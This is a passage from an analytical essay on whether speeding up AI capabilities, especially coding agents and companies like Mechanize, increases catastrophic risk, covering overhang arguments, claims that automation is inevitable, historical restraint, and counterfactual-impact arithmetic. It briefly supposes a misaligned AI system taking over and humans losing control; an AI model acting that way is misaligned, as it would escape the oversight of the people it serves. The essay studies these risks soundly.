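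*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes two alignment researchers who take this risk seriously, Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah. Christiano thought that avoiding reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models using people's judgements of their answers, would lead people to underestimate AI for longer. He thought this would slow progress at first but make it faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. Shah worried that unused computing power and better algorithms would make it easier for a misaligned system to take over.

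Slow progress in coding agents raises a similar concern if companies keep buying chips in the meantime. The first AI able to do a researcher's job would arrive when more chips are available, so companies could immediately run more copies of it and more experiments. AI progress might then accelerate more sharply than if the same AI had arrived earlier. A slowdown that also limited chips and research on algorithms would avoid much of this problem.

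*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replies that using up an overhang means discovering capabilities sooner. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user has a model write out its reasoning before answering. For a few years, the technique was little known outside a small circle of people who played the game AI Dungeon. Once it became widely known, AI companies trained models to reason this way, and the models became considerably more capable.

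The discussion that followed produced two conditions for closing an overhang early. It must be almost certain that someone would have to close it eventually, and closing it early must not speed up anything that comes afterwards. For example, impressive results must not attract extra investment, and longer experience with better systems must not lead to further discoveries. The overhang also must not be the only thing holding back AGI. In the ideal case, half of the remaining progress would happen today, and then progress would stop completely until the world had caught up with its original schedule.

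Coding agents fit these conditions badly. Companies use them to make further discoveries, and commercial success attracts more investment. Releasing them earlier may make one later jump smaller, but it also brings later capabilities forward. One commenter pointed out that this effect is easy to overstate, because if capabilities grow exponentially, a sudden doubling brings every later level forward by the same amount, one doubling time. The overhang argument therefore works only if a smoother path is worth more than the months lost.

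### Letting careful developers lead

Some people who accept that advanced AI is dangerous still want a careful company to move fast, because if it is ahead when AGI becomes possible, it can use its lead to pause for safety tests. Bostrom considers this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator, ends when a rival catches up and is unlikely to turn into a permanent ban. If the danger is clear enough, the rival might also agree to stop.

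Suppose a careful company speeds up the whole field by six months and gains a three-month lead at AGI. On safety grounds, this is worthwhile only if a month of safety work on a finished system is worth more than two months of work beforehand. Bostrom's view that safety research will progress fastest just after AGI makes this plausible. But the company must also keep its lead and use it to pause. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, neither could safely pause alone, though Bostrom thinks they might agree to stop large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors verify it.

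Almost any developer can also claim to be the careful one. Häggström makes this criticism of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote a long essay on the dangers of AI but insisted on advancing its capabilities. Häggström fears that ambition, more than money, could distort Amodei's judgement. That does not show Amodei is wrong, but a company with a strong interest in leading is a poor judge of whether its lead makes the world safer.

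The argument also applies poorly to Mechanize, because a company that sells training tasks to several laboratories speeds up careful and careless developers alike. For the argument to apply, its founders would have needed to choose customers by how safely those customers worked. The later deal with Google also helped a company that was trying to catch up.

### Is superintelligence decades away?

Responding to Mechanize's launch in 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the case for practical automation depends heavily on when superintelligence will arrive. If it is decades away, automating office work mainly gives people useful services sooner. If it is near, automating that work also brings superintelligence closer and leaves less time to make it safe. Someone who wanted only the everyday benefits would then have to choose projects very carefully, because data used to train a model for a job can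 also make it more capable in general.

Mechanize's founders expected a long wait for advanced AI. In April 2025 Ege Erdil told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, an investor in the company, that AI able to do everything a remote worker does might arrive around 2045. Tamay Besiroglu expected it about five years, or 20%, sooner. He reasoned that AI had gained a major new ability, such as mastering games or language, about once every three years, while training compute grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude in total. Several abilities were still missing, including working coherently over long periods, and he thought compute could grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before AI would take up a sizeable share of the world's output.

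Erdil also said that he had never seen a reasoning model produce a mathematical concept that a mathematician would find even slightly interesting, and Besiroglu thought models were poor at inventing new conceptual schemes. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major problem about the limits of efficient computation. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The founders were describing the models of early 2025, but they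 treated this weakness as evidence that progress would be slow, and the weakness lasted less than two years.

Besiroglu gave OpenAI about a 40% chance of reaching $100 billion in revenue. He said that reaching it would not change his mind much, but that reaching $500 billion would. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. OpenAI alone was therefore below $100 billion, but the industry had grown very quickly.

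Other forecasters have moved their dates earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in three months, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised its estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI R&D by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Both forecasts are for milestones that are easier than automating everything a remote worker does.

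The forecast for 2045 could therefore still be right. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes mounting evidence of acceleration but gives four reasons why AGI might take much longer. Besiroglu's test was whether an AI could finish a newly released video game that it had never seen or read about. Success in coding and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, does not show that AI would pass this test.

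But AI can speed up AI research long before it can do every remote job. The founders thought this would matter less than others expected, because research requires many skills and depends heavily on computing power. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, is evidence against their view, though a doubling is far from an intelligence explosion. According to Mowshowitz's account of the interview, Besiroglu also accepted that such an explosion would be quite likely if AGI arrived by 2027, because that would mean AGI needed less computing power than he expected.

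Barnett's case depends less on when advanced AI arrives, since he would favour acceleration even if he expected a software singularity. Evidence that a year's delay makes catastrophe substantially less likely would count against his case.

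## Whether the automation of software engineering is inevitable

Someone who expects faster AI to do more harm than good might still help to build it if they thought it would arrive anyway. Barnett and colleagues made this argument in October 2025, in *The future of AI is already written*. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the bottom. The argument covers every job, including software engineering, and has five premises:

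1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, which limits the order in which people can develop them. Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses.
2. Once the earlier technologies exist, several people soon reach the next one independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium. In 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed almost identical telephone designs on the same day.
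3. Societies without contact develop similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, they had irrigation, currency, street grids and a standing army, after more than 10,000 years of separate development.
4. Attempts to prevent a technology fail if it quickly gives its users an overwhelming advantage that they cannot get in another way.
5. AI that replaces workers gives such an advantage. A company can run a thousand copies without hiring anyone, whereas a tool that assists workers always needs a person to use it.

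"The future of AI is already written" concludes that full automation is inevitable, and that people can only choose whether to hasten it or wait for others to bring it about.

### Inventors and isolated societies

A technology cannot appear before the technologies it depends on, but it can appear long after them. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* (Maas, 2022) points out that people had been weaving for five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to make a drug from it until 1939, even though bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time.

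Simultaneous invention is better evidence for Barnett and colleagues' view. It suggests that a technology is rarely delayed long by the absence of one particular inventor, so a single engineer can probably change little. But Hall and Héroult were both free to experiment, so their case cannot show what would have happened if their governments had restricted research on aluminium. The examples also include only technologies that someone was already trying to invent.

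The example closest to AI is GPT-4. Barnett and colleagues infer from the revenue of the chip company Nvidia that enough computing power to train such a model first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. But if the supply of chips largely determines when such a model is trained, anyone who can limit the supply can change the date.

The supply of chips also depends on what people decide to fund. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, Luke Drago points out that OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return. Google chose to publish the transformer's design, and most people at OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to succeed. Its success set off an investment boom that paid for many more chips. Drago concludes that such choices brought general AI decades closer. A gain of decades is hard to reconcile with the two-year gap before GPT-4, and a gain of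 a few years is easier to believe. A company could not have trained GPT-4 much earlier, and if many others were trying, the model would not have stayed undiscovered for long.

The comparison between societies has a similar weakness, because societies may converge over thousands of years and still differ by centuries in when they adopt a particular technology. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations made independently. Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport, and that the Maya built a paved road more than sixty miles long but had no carts to put on it. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals, though people could have pushed handcarts. The Greeks built a mechanical computer for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex for about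 fifteen centuries. The historical pattern therefore cannot show whether full automation will arrive in 2035 or 2065.

### Why some bans fail

Barnett and colleagues give several examples of failed restrictions. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing but did not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, but its controls collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

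They also discuss two apparent counterexamples. They attribute many countries' restrictions on nuclear power to the availability of coal, gas and other substitutes. No country has pursued human cloning, but cloning would take decades or centuries to bring a competitive advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one generation. They think nuclear weapons are a better test because no conventional weapon comes close to their power. Many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread.

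Drago objects that this reasoning is unfalsifiable. If people give up a technology, defenders of the reasoning can always reply that the technology's advantage must not have been decisive. The objection is fair if people judge the advantage only afterwards, but they can instead estimate a technology's value first and then check whether anyone pursued it. Several of the historical studies below do roughly this.

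Even nuclear weapons are mixed evidence for inevitability. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered, most of which ended without a weapon. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, eight decades after the first test. Governments limited how many countries built the bomb, although they did not prevent the first one.

This is only partly reassuring about AI, because the first sufficiently dangerous system might cause a catastrophe. But inventing something may be easier to prevent than copying it. Jeffrey Heninger argues in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* that innovation requires skilled people, capital, the rule of law and the prospect of profit, so few countries do much of it. Copying requires less, because the designs already exist and everyone can see the benefits. Nuclear weapons are an exception, since a country that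 knows the design still has to produce enriched uranium or plutonium. A trained AI model is much easier to copy.

### Eventual automation and the choice to hasten it

The word "inevitable" can express three different claims:

- Full automation will happen eventually.
- It will happen on a particular date, whatever anyone does.
- It will happen in the same way, whatever anyone does.

The historical argument best supports the claim that software engineering will be automated eventually. Barnett and colleagues do not argue that the date is fixed. They accept that delaying or regulating a technology "may be possible", and they end by inviting engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", which assumes that people can bring the date forward.

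Drago sees a contradiction in recruiting people to bring about something inevitable, and compares it to Marx writing a pamphlet to urge workers to start a revolution he considered a law of history. But a person can consistently believe that automation is certain and want it to happen sooner. They contradict themselves only if they also think the date is fixed.

Even if software engineering will eventually be automated, whether to hasten it remains an open question, because the safety argument is about timing. The formula for *P*(*T*) is already based on the assumption that dangerous AI will arrive. In the earlier example with a 20% risk and *g* at 10%, three more years of preparation would lower the risk to 14.6%. Grace suspects that people often overlook this and treat a temporary delay as if it were no delay at all.

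To justify acceleration, Barnett and colleagues therefore need their separate claim that full automation is desirable. If its benefits outweigh the added risk, accelerating it is right whether or not it is inevitable. If the risk is greater, even a temporary delay is worthwhile.

Their evidence does not fully support the claim that automation will happen in the same way. They write that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, but that still allows differences that matter. Michael Nielsen (2024) notes in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that the danger from intercontinental missiles depends partly on whether an effective missile shield exists before many countries deploy them. In AI, too, it may matter whether reliable oversight methods come a few years before or after systems that can do a researcher's job.

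People can also choose to support a technology before it is the cheapest option, and that support can make it competitive. Drago gives the example of renewable energy, which governments and investors helped to make competitive by supporting it for years while fossil fuels were cheaper. The example does not show that tools for human workers could compete with full automation indefinitely, since an AI that needs no supervision would have a large cost advantage.

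Someone can also believe that technology determines the course of history without believing that the outcome will be good. *Water Above the Ocean* accepts a form of this determinism and sees it as a reason to fear AI. It argues that governments that no longer depend on their citizens' work may have little reason to treat those citizens well.

Predictions of inevitable progress also have an uneven record. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces part of their history to the historian Henry Adams, who started from the growth of coal extraction and predicted in 1909 that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 1993 the computer scientist Vernor Vinge added a social cause, arguing that people would stop at nothing to be first to build superintelligent machines.

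Fisher and Severini argue that believing in this kind of transformation creates pressure to reach it first. A company that thinks its rivals will certainly build advanced AI has a reason to hurry, and by hurrying it gives them the same reason. The prediction is therefore partly self-fulfilling, though it may still be true. Evidence that companies are racing doesn't show that they would race without this belief.

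### Valuable technologies that people held back

People have held back technologies often enough that the history provides some evidence about AI. Grace lists many technologies that people slowed for safety or ethical reasons. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year. Researchers working on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, organised a moratorium and then agreed to guidelines that banned certain experiments.

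Three case studies by Heninger for the research group AI Impacts examine what made restraint possible. One covers spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, a form of geoengineering. The group's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this could stop or reverse global warming for $1 billion to $10 billion a year. By mid-century, the benefits would be worth roughly $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year worldwide, and at least tens of billions to a large country. A large country could therefore profit by acting alone, but none has tried.

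Governments say that too little research exists to know whether geoengineering is safe. Research is scarce partly because most climate scientists oppose it and environmental groups campaign against particular experiments. This resistance depends heavily on professional norms. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers on geoengineering increased more than twentyfold in two years, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. Barnett and colleagues could answer that geoengineering offers no quick advantage yet because its benefits are still decades away.

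Countries restricted nuclear power even though it offered more immediate benefits. Italy banned it, and safety rules in the United States made plants about ten times as expensive to build. Until around 1970, each doubling of total capacity had cut construction costs by a steady fraction. Regulation and public opposition then reduced the number of plants and limited small experiments with new designs, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply and safely. As Barnett and colleagues say, substitutes for nuclear power made this restraint easier, but AI Impacts estimates that restrictions have still sometimes cost a country tens of billions of dollars and caused thousands of deaths a year.

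The third case, human challenge trials, is harder to explain by substitutes or a distant payoff. In these trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment or vaccine. They might have brought COVID-19 vaccines into use more than a month sooner, saving many thousands of lives and billions or even trillions of dollars. Yet nobody ran one for a COVID-19 vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines by ordinary methods. The obstacle was ethical norms, which review boards enforced. A company that ignored them would have risked its standing among doctors and perhaps its whole business.

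However, vaccine makers would not have received most of that value, and they could expect to sell their vaccines a month later anyway. The public suffered most of the harm from the delay. According to AI Impacts, the main reason to doubt that these cases show strong resistance to temptation is that it is unclear who could have profited. Society's ability to give up enormous benefits doesn't establish that a company will give up enormous profits.

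Historical surveys probably miss some cases of successful restraint. Maas argues that abandoned projects become footnotes or leave no public record, while everyone remembers the dangerous weapons that governments built. But lists of abandoned technologies also include some that were abandoned for reasons other than restraint. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, although weak batteries may be a better explanation.

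AI also lacks several conditions that helped restrain technologies in the past. Maas mentions long development without earnings, control of projects by a single institution, and public aversion. A contributor to the Effective Altruism forum discussion *Efficacy of AI activism* adds that none of the restrained technologies had companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. Policymakers also did not consider those technologies uniquely important for national competitiveness.

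Finally, partial restraint may achieve less with AI than with nuclear power. A country that builds half as many nuclear plants produces about half as much waste from them. But if a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, stopping most developers would not be enough to prevent one. Stopping them could still give researchers more time if they were the developers furthest ahead.

### The incentives to build coding agents

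Coding agents pass Barnett and colleagues' test for a technology that is hard to stop, because they are useful as soon as a company adopts them and their developers receive much of the value. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports that business spending on AI coding grew 7.7-fold in a year. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, based these figures on a survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at American companies and its own market analysis.

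Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex account for $24 billion of the total, or about 70%. A year earlier they earned about $1 billion between them, which implies a share of roughly a quarter. Smaller companies such as Cursor, Cognition, Factory and Lovable earn most of the remaining $10 billion. Their combined revenue grew 2.9-fold, but the two leaders accounted for most of the market's growth.

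Revenue can also move quickly between the leaders. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), Claude Code's annualised revenue rose from about $2.5 billion in February 2026 to more than $14 billion in June. Its growth then slowed, while Codex passed 20 million weekly users in August. A company that paused its work on coding agents could expect to lose customers to its main rival within months.

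Anthropic has told investors much the same in its October securities filing, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The company's central business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. It says it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. It has also committed to buying about $800 billion of computing power, which would be very hard to pay for without much more revenue. A filing has to warn investors about competition, so some of this language is routine, but the spending commitments are real constraints.

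These incentives make it very unlikely that the leading companies will stop voluntarily, one at a time, but they do not rule out a decision that binds them all. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a country's own interests. It can do so if the expected harm from losing control exceeds the expected benefit of getting ahead of rivals. Under current conditions, the model supports a moratorium only in a limited range of cases, but that range widens as governments become more afraid of losing control.

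### How few companies would have to slow down

More companies sell coding agents than could keep improving them, because many of the smaller ones build on models from larger developers. According to Rojas, Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on access to language models, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. If these three developers slowed down together, most companies that sell coding agents would have to wait for better models or find another supplier.

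The main alternative is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best are Chinese and trail the leading American models by some months. If only American companies stopped, Chinese developers could probably match today's best models within that time. Their progress might then slow, because they could no longer learn from the leaders' new methods or train on the outputs of stronger models. The present gap is therefore evidence of how soon others could replace existing agents, but not of how quickly they could develop much better ones.

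The concentration of computing power is the strongest reason to think that people can still choose the pace of automation. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, points out that a handful of factories make virtually all advanced AI chips, and that relatively few large data centres contain most of the world's AI computing power. (He is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.) Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so governments could find and limit most such training if they agreed to.

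Running a finished model takes only a few chips, and the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Nobody could reliably withdraw the coding agents that people have already downloaded. Controlling existing agents is therefore comparable to the failed attempts to control encryption, but training their successors is more like nuclear power because it still requires large facilities that are hard to hide.

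This difference will shrink as training becomes more efficient. Peter Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slower rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,200 in four years. At the faster rate, it would take fewer than 30 in two years. Governments would then have to monitor far more places, and they could not undo the discoveries that made training more efficient.

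If better coding agents speed up AI research, they would speed up those discoveries. Agents that could do the research themselves would also weaken any limit on AI progress that relied on tracking human researchers. Building them sooner therefore leaves governments less time to choose a slower pace. Later automation may become impossible to stop partly because companies such as Mechanize sped up the earlier stages.

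## How much one engineer's or one company's work changes the pace

Governments acting together might change the pace of automation by years. One engineer, or one company among many, changes it far less, and people who build coding agents often give this as a reason not to worry about their own contribution. To check that reasoning, they need to estimate how much sooner their work brings advanced AI and how much danger that adds.

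### Calculating one contribution

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if someone acts and what would have happened otherwise. For a year's work on AI, the time gained is:

time gained = (share of the field's yearly progress) × (1 year) × (fraction that nobody else would have supplied)

The harm follows from how much risk each lost year of preparation adds:

added risk = (time gained) × (risk added per year of preparation lost)

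Suppose a company supplies 1% of the field's progress in a year. Suppose also that without it, other companies would have made up 80% of that contribution by hiring its engineers, winning its customers and finding many of the same improvements. The company's work that year then moves the field ahead by 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 years, or about 17.5 hours. If moving the field ahead by a full year adds 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, the company adds 0.002 × 0.02 = 0.00004, or 1 in 25,000.

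Even a small share of AI progress can carry large expected harms and benefits. If advanced AI arrived 17.5 hours early, it would almost certainly make no difference, but there is a small chance that those hours would decide whether someone finds a fatal flaw in time. If the resulting catastrophe killed all eight billion people, a 1 in 25,000 risk of it would amount to 320,000 expected deaths. If advanced AI would instead prevent every death, having it 17.5 hours sooner would save about 124,000 people.

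The example uses the company's share of all AI progress. If the company instead supplies 1% of progress in coding agents, the 17.5 hours are *c* in the earlier formula, and multiplying by *s* gives the effect on overall progress. With *s* at 0.3, the company speeds up the field by about 5 hours and adds a risk of about 1 in 83,000.

In *Anonymous advice*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked experts whether people worried about AI should take jobs that advance capabilities. One expert noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more person would enlarge the field by 1/6,000. If someone else would have done 80% of that person's work anyway, a year of it moves the field forward by 17.5 minutes and adds a risk of 1 in 1.5 million, or about 5,300 expected deaths. The replacement rate may be higher, because an employer can usually hire someone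 almost as good. At 95%, a year's work moves the field forward by about 4 minutes and adds a risk of 1 in 6 million. The field has also grown since 2021, so an average person's share is smaller.

The fraction of the company's work that others would replace is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and the result is very sensitive to it. If others would replace only half of the work, the company moves the field forward by 44 hours instead of 17.5. A company's lead over its rivals puts a rough upper limit on how much it can speed up the field. If the closest rival is three months behind and would have reached the same point without the leader's help, the leader brings that point forward by at most three months, however large its share of progress. The limit is rough because rivals learn from the leader and might be slower without it.

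The evidence is mixed on whether AI companies could have replaced Mechanize's work. *CodeMidas* shows that they had other ways to get training tasks, but the price Google reportedly discussed for its deal with Mechanize suggests that Google could not quickly get the same skills elsewhere.

### The dispute about compounding

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his 2017–2020 work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Critics said the method had made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous capabilities. Christiano answered that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but thought others would almost certainly have developed it by then.

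Conjecture, an AI safety company, replied three weeks later with *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*. It argued that researchers cannot assume someone else would soon have had the same idea, because few people worked at the frontier and they faced little commercial pressure before ChatGPT. It also argued that even a small step taken slightly early can have large effects, because progress compounds. A graph showed two exponential curves, one of which got a small early boost and reached a lethal level of AI years before the other.

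In the comments, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, disputed the graph. He argued that the "small" boost equaled a third to a half of all the time left before catastrophe, so the contributor would have had to achieve as much as everyone else combined does in that time. He also argued that compounding adds nothing to the calculation if growth is exponential.

The mathematics supports him. Let capability be *C*(*t*) = *C*₀ · e^(*kt*), where *k* is the growth rate, and suppose a contribution multiplies it once by 1 + *ε*. AI then reaches every later level sooner by:

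time gained = ln(1 + *ε*) ÷ *k*

A one-off improvement makes AI reach a dangerous level of capability sooner, by as long as the rest of the field would have needed to make the same improvement. If capability doubles every year, a one-off gain of 10% makes this happen about 50 days sooner, whether the dangerous level is two years away or twenty. The gap in capability between progress with and without the gain keeps widening, but the gap in time stays the same.

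Conjecture's side answered with the example of a discovery that brings in $2 billion of investment today and, at 20% annual growth, is worth far more ten years later. The $2 billion would indeed grow to about $12 billion. But if total investment starts at $200 billion and grows at the same rate, the extra money stays at 1% of the total. Throughout, investment reaches any given level 20 days sooner.

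Shah also argued that if other people would have done the same work, the harm is small, but that isn't a reason to do it. Someone who wants to justify working purely on capabilities still has to show some benefit. This applies directly to work on coding agents.

### Gains that fade and gains that last

Shah's result holds if the pace of progress depends only on how far AI has already advanced. But the pace also depends on processes that run on their own schedules, such as producing chips and training new researchers. In the comments on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, Christiano found it very plausible that making AI look a year more advanced would bring the later stages forward by only half a year, because these other processes still take time.

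In a simple model, a contribution saves the field a fixed amount of research work. The inputs to AI research have roughly tripled each year. At that rate, work that would take the field ten days now would take a little over three days next year and about one day the year after. If the contribution doesn't affect how fast the inputs grow, putting the field ten days ahead today brings forward a milestone two years away by only about a day.

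This changes once AI does all the research, because better software then immediately provides more research labour. If an improvement arrives ten days sooner, so does the larger AI workforce that follows from it, and the lead stays at ten days. Automating AI research therefore makes each contributor's effect on the date more lasting, although part of the lead still fades if chips arrive on their own schedule and limit progress.

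If the pace of progress depends only on how advanced AI is, an early gain stays the same size even when progress is faster than exponential, though one commenter wondered whether it would grow. In the earlier schedule of nine doublings, the first takes 4.5 months. If a contribution halves that time, every later doubling also comes exactly 2.25 months sooner. The same contribution saves more time when it is made earlier. Supplying a tenth of a doubling saves about two weeks during the first doubling but only a day and a half during the ninth.

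Compounding matters when a contribution speeds up research instead of supplying a single result. A tool that makes all AI research 1% faster for five years puts the field 18 days ahead of where it would have been. If others would have built an equally good tool within six months, the gain is less than two days. Coding agents are tools of this kind, so their effect on the pace depends as much on how long they stay ahead of the alternatives as on how good they are.

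There is little evidence about how long gains last in practice. A commenter from the research group AI Impacts said that in preliminary data on AI and other technologies, large advances did not seem to affect the rate of later progress. That would favour Shah's model over one in which leads fade, but the data set was small and the commenter had not done a rigorous statistical analysis.

Christiano also thought that time close to the danger was worth more than time in 2023. If the field lost a year of preparation then but regained six months close to the danger, when time was twice as useful, it would break even. He guessed that faster progress had been beneficial until about the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and had probably been harmful since. The argument that early time is worth less is harder to apply in late 2026, because if AI is already responsible for much of the acceleration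 at Anthropic, a year lost now may be one of the more valuable ones.

### Many people making the same calculation

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* also objects that if every alignment researcher reasoned as Christiano did, their accelerations "would quickly add up". The calculation for a single company does understate the combined effect. Suppose a hundred companies each supply 1% of a year's progress, and each correctly expects others to replace 80% of its work if it stops. Each calculates that its work moves the field forward by 17.5 hours, and these figures add up to 73 days. But if all of them stopped for a year, the field would lose the whole year. The individual calculations leave out four fifths of the effect because each assumes that the other 99 companies will carry on.

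The 17.5-hour figure is correct for a company that decides alone, and the one-year figure is correct for a rule that binds everyone. The effect of a decision that influences others falls in between. If an engineer's resignation persuades nine colleagues to resign, the engineer should count the work of all ten people and assume that a smaller share of it will be replaced, because ten good engineers are harder to replace than one.

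Christiano's answer to the objection was to do the sum for all safety researchers together. He multiplied three numbers:

- *A*, the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, which he put at 1% to 10%.
- *B*, how much a safety researcher advances capabilities by accident, compared with someone doing it on purpose. He guessed 10%.
- *C*, how much worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month. He guessed 10.

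The product is 1% to 10%, so the accidental harm would cancel at most a tenth of the good that safety research does. After further corrections, Christiano's estimate was about 1%. He thought many people in AI safety would put *B* nearer 100%, and some as high as 1,000% for good alignment work, which would make the harm a major consideration. The objection that small effects add up does not undermine this calculation, because *A* covers the whole group. But the calculation does not justify building coding agents for their own sake. That work advances capabilities on purpose, so *B* is 100% by definition, and there may be no safety research to offset the harm.

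In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement urging the US government to support an international framework able to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories said that competition prevents any one company from slowing down alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by continuing, whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all stopped.

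In the earlier example, the company's employees face a 1 in 25,000 chance of dying because of its work that year. They might accept that risk in exchange for a good job and still support a rule that removes the 1 in 50 risk from the whole field's progress. But signing such a statement takes little sacrifice, so it is weaker evidence of how worried they are than resigning would be.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a 2026 paper, proposes that researchers promise to stop capabilities work for a set number of months. The promise would bind them only if enough colleagues at every leading developer made it too. A website would show how many people had signed at each company, without naming the companies, and would keep the signatories' names secret until the condition was met.

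If a signature had a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a halt that delayed the field by three months, it would delay the field by about 2.2 hours on average, compared with 17.5 minutes for the average researcher who stops working for a year. These figures are invented. A halt also faces serious obstacles. Researchers could lose their jobs, and those on some American visas would have 60 days to find a new employer. Chinese researchers might face closer government scrutiny. One commenter estimated that less trustworthy developers were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a longer pause would need their staff to take part.

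### Money and attention

A successful product can speed up the field by attracting investment, even if others could easily have built it. The comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* contain a detailed dispute over how much ChatGPT did this. A critic argued that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, mostly because of RLHF.

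Christiano objected that models were already much better than the public realised, and that people would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He thought ChatGPT had therefore mostly brought investment forward. He also warned against crediting single events with so much investment that the total across all such events would far exceed the investment that took place. He later conceded that this argument was too strict. If a hundred independent events each raise or lower investment by $10 billion, their combined effect is typically only about $100 billion, because many of them cancel out.

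Christiano and the critic disagreed less than they had first seemed to. The critic estimated that total investment in AI was $200 billion to $500 billion a year and that ChatGPT had increased it by 2% to 5%, which Christiano found reasonable. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because more of the new money would go directly into building AGI and because the release had started a race between Microsoft and Google. The critic worried even more that additional large competitors would make AI harder to regulate.

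Even Christiano's lowest figure is almost ten times the 17.5 hours in the example. Both estimates date from early 2023, before most of the investment boom. This makes the higher estimate look more plausible, though GPT-4 might have started the boom a few months later anyway.

Coding agents attract money in the same way. An engineer who slightly improves a popular agent may therefore affect the pace more through revenue than through the research the agent speeds up. A supplier of training tasks attracts less investment directly, but it helps its customers' products succeed.

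Attention to AI can also do good. *In favor of accelerating problems you're trying to solve*, an April 2023 reply to Conjecture, argues that speeding up AI is acceptable if it makes society adapt enough. Its main example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download. According to the post, it did not bring superintelligence closer but made people take the problem of fake images seriously. The argument applies much better to a harmless demonstration than to a coding agent, which shows people what AI can do but also speeds up AI research. One commenter added that learning from small accidents works only if people know where the real danger begins and can stop before reaching it.

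### Ideas that nobody else was close to

An average replacement rate of 80% can include a few contributions that nobody would have replaced for years. Christiano and his critic disagreed about whether RLHF was one of them. The critic pointed out that the only other developer focused on capabilities that had set up its own RLHF training before ChatGPT was Anthropic, whose staff were largely the same people. Christiano replied that the team behind ChatGPT would have found RLHF or something equally good without him.

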